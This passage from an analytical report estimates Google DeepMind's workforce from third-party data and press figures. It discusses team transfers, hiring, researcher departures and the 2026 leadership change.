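| April–June 2023 | 1,917 | Revelio Labs | Estimate from public data | People identified as DeepMind staff, worldwide |
| October–December 2023 | 2,068 | Revelio Labs | Estimate from public data | As above |
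| October–December 2024 | 2,914 | Revelio Labs | Estimate from public data | As above |
| January–March 2025 | 3,008 | Revelio Labs | Estimate from public data | As above |
| March 2025 | around 5,600 | The Information | Press figure | Staff under Hassabis, including transferred teams |
| August 2025 | about 6,000 | The Wall Street Journal | Press figure | DeepMind's workforce, not defined further |
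| March 2026 | 4,013 | Revelio Labs | Estimate from public data | People identified as DeepMind staff, worldwide |
| Early 2026 | around 8,000 | MokaHR | No source given | Not defined |

None of these figures comes from a company statement. The two press figures for 2025 are close enough to support each other, though both newsrooms may have relied on the same people inside Google. Both figures are round numbers, so they don't show that the lab added 400 people between March and August.

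The Information's page still gave the headcount as 5,600 in September 2025, "up from 2,500 two years ago". The March version has the same wording, so the site probably updated other parts of the page but not the headcount. A reader who found only the September version would date the 2,500 to September 2023, five months after the merger.

Revelio Labs' estimates are much lower than the press figures. In early 2025 it counted 3,008 people, just over half of the 5,600 that The Information reported, probably because many people who joined the lab from elsewhere in Google still listed Google as their employer. The merger supports this explanation, since Revelio's count rose by only about 120 in the quarter when Brain joined, far less than even the lowest estimate of Brain's size.

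Its later growth is hard to interpret for the same reason. Someone who changed "Google" to "Google DeepMind" on a profile in 2025 would look like a new recruit. The job categories also place 883 people, or 22% of the total, in sales and marketing, which is odd for a research lab.

Revelio's page gives the rise from 3,008 to 4,013 in the year to March 2026 as 2.5%, but it is actually 33%. The other annual percentages in its table are wrong in the same way, so only the counts are usable.

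Revelio's regional split is more helpful because it can be used to estimate the lab's British staff without the accounts. Northern Europe, which normally includes Britain in such classifications, had 1,026 people in March 2026, or about 26% of the total. North America had 56%. Northern Europe's share of the 6,000 people reported in 2025 would be about 1,550, which is within the range of 900 to 1,800 estimated from the staff costs. But the true share is lower if the staff missing from Revelio's count are mostly former Google teams in California.

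The worldwide headcount can't be used to calculate a cost per head from the UK accounts. Wikipedia lists the 6,000 employees in the same box as the UK company's 2024 revenue and profit, which makes this mistake easy to make. Dividing that company's £1,011.9 million of staff costs by 6,000 gives about £169,000 per employee, less than a third of the 2024 figure for Anthropic's British arm. The result is so low because most of the lab's staff are in North America.

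### Hiring and transferred teams

Google has moved several teams into the lab since the merger. In October 2024, it transferred the team that builds the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. Neowin's *Google moves Gemini app team under DeepMind to better compete with OpenAI* described the aim as closer collaboration between research and product staff. According to The Information, by the spring of 2025 Hassabis had also taken over the team behind AI Studio, Google's software for developers who build apps with Gemini, and research teams that were building AI models elsewhere in Google.

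DeepMind's 1,000 people in 2020 worked for a research lab, but after these transfers, the 5,600 in 2025 included people who run a consumer product and support outside developers. When Google announced new leadership for the lab in August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis listed the Gemini app and developer teams among the lab's responsibilities in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, so a current headcount should include them too.

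Searches have found no headcount for any of the transferred teams. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the lab's research and engineering headcount had grown by 27% a year since 2022. The figure comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information.

At 27% a year, a lab of 2,500 people would have grown to about 4,000 after two years. The Information's figure was 5,600, about 1,600 higher. If those 1,600 people were transfers, hiring and transfers each account for about half of the 3,100 people the lab gained between early 2023 and early 2025.

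That split is rough. Zeki's rate is an average over a longer period, and it leaves out managers, customer-facing staff and non-technical staff. It may also count some transferred engineers as growth, in which case hiring contributed less than half. Revelio's counts grew by 29% a year over the same two years and would give almost the same split, but they also come from public data and could have the same errors.

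Job adverts provide a separate check. Revelio Labs found about 42 new DeepMind postings a month in 2024, or roughly 500 over the year, while the lab's headcount rose by 846. The rise exceeded the number of postings, even before allowing for adverts to replace leavers. The largest quarterly rise in the series, almost 400, came at the end of 2024, when the Gemini app team arrived. In 2025 there were more postings (907) than the rise in headcount (764).

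This suggests transfers mattered more in 2024 and ordinary hiring more in 2025. But one advert can fill several jobs, and labs recruit many senior researchers without advertising, so the comparison can't show how many staff came from either.

### Departures and new leadership in 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 and became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. He was still in charge at the end of November, when Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reported on an interview with him. Google did not give a headcount or mention job cuts when it announced the change.

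Several prominent researchers left around the time of the announcement. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, had gone to OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him. David Silver, who led work on AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to found a start-up.

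These nine people matter far more to the lab's research than to its headcount, since they are only about 0.15% of a staff of 6,000. Microsoft's much-reported recruitment in 2025 was also small. Windows Central put it at 24 people from Google, or 0.4% of the lab if all of them came from DeepMind.

Zeki's data cover many more people and show that the lab was still growing. Nolan reported that about two people in research and advanced engineering joined for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The article doesn't give the number of leavers, so these shares can't be turned into a count.

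Growth had probably slowed by the summer of 2026. When two people join for each one who leaves, the net gain equals the number of leavers, so if 10% of staff left in a year, headcount would grow by 10%. To keep growing at 27% a year, the lab would have to lose 27% of its technical staff annually and hire twice as many, which seems unlikely.

Both quarters in Zeki's comparison were unusual, though. Brain joined during the earlier one, and if Zeki counted any of Brain's staff as arrivals, the ratio of twelve to one overstates hiring. The later quarter wasn't over when Zeki compiled its data in August, and it included the departures around the change of leadership.

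In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Rivals were expanding quickly in the region, so DeepMind's share could have fallen even if it hired as many people as before.

A researcher who moves from the UK to California stays in the lab's headcount but may drop out of the UK company's staff costs. The Straits Times reported that Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important AI coding project, had moved to California. If many people followed, the UK company's staff costs could fall while the lab kept growing. There is no sign yet of a move on that scale, and according to *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026), a Google spokesperson said that much of the lab's leadership would stay in London.
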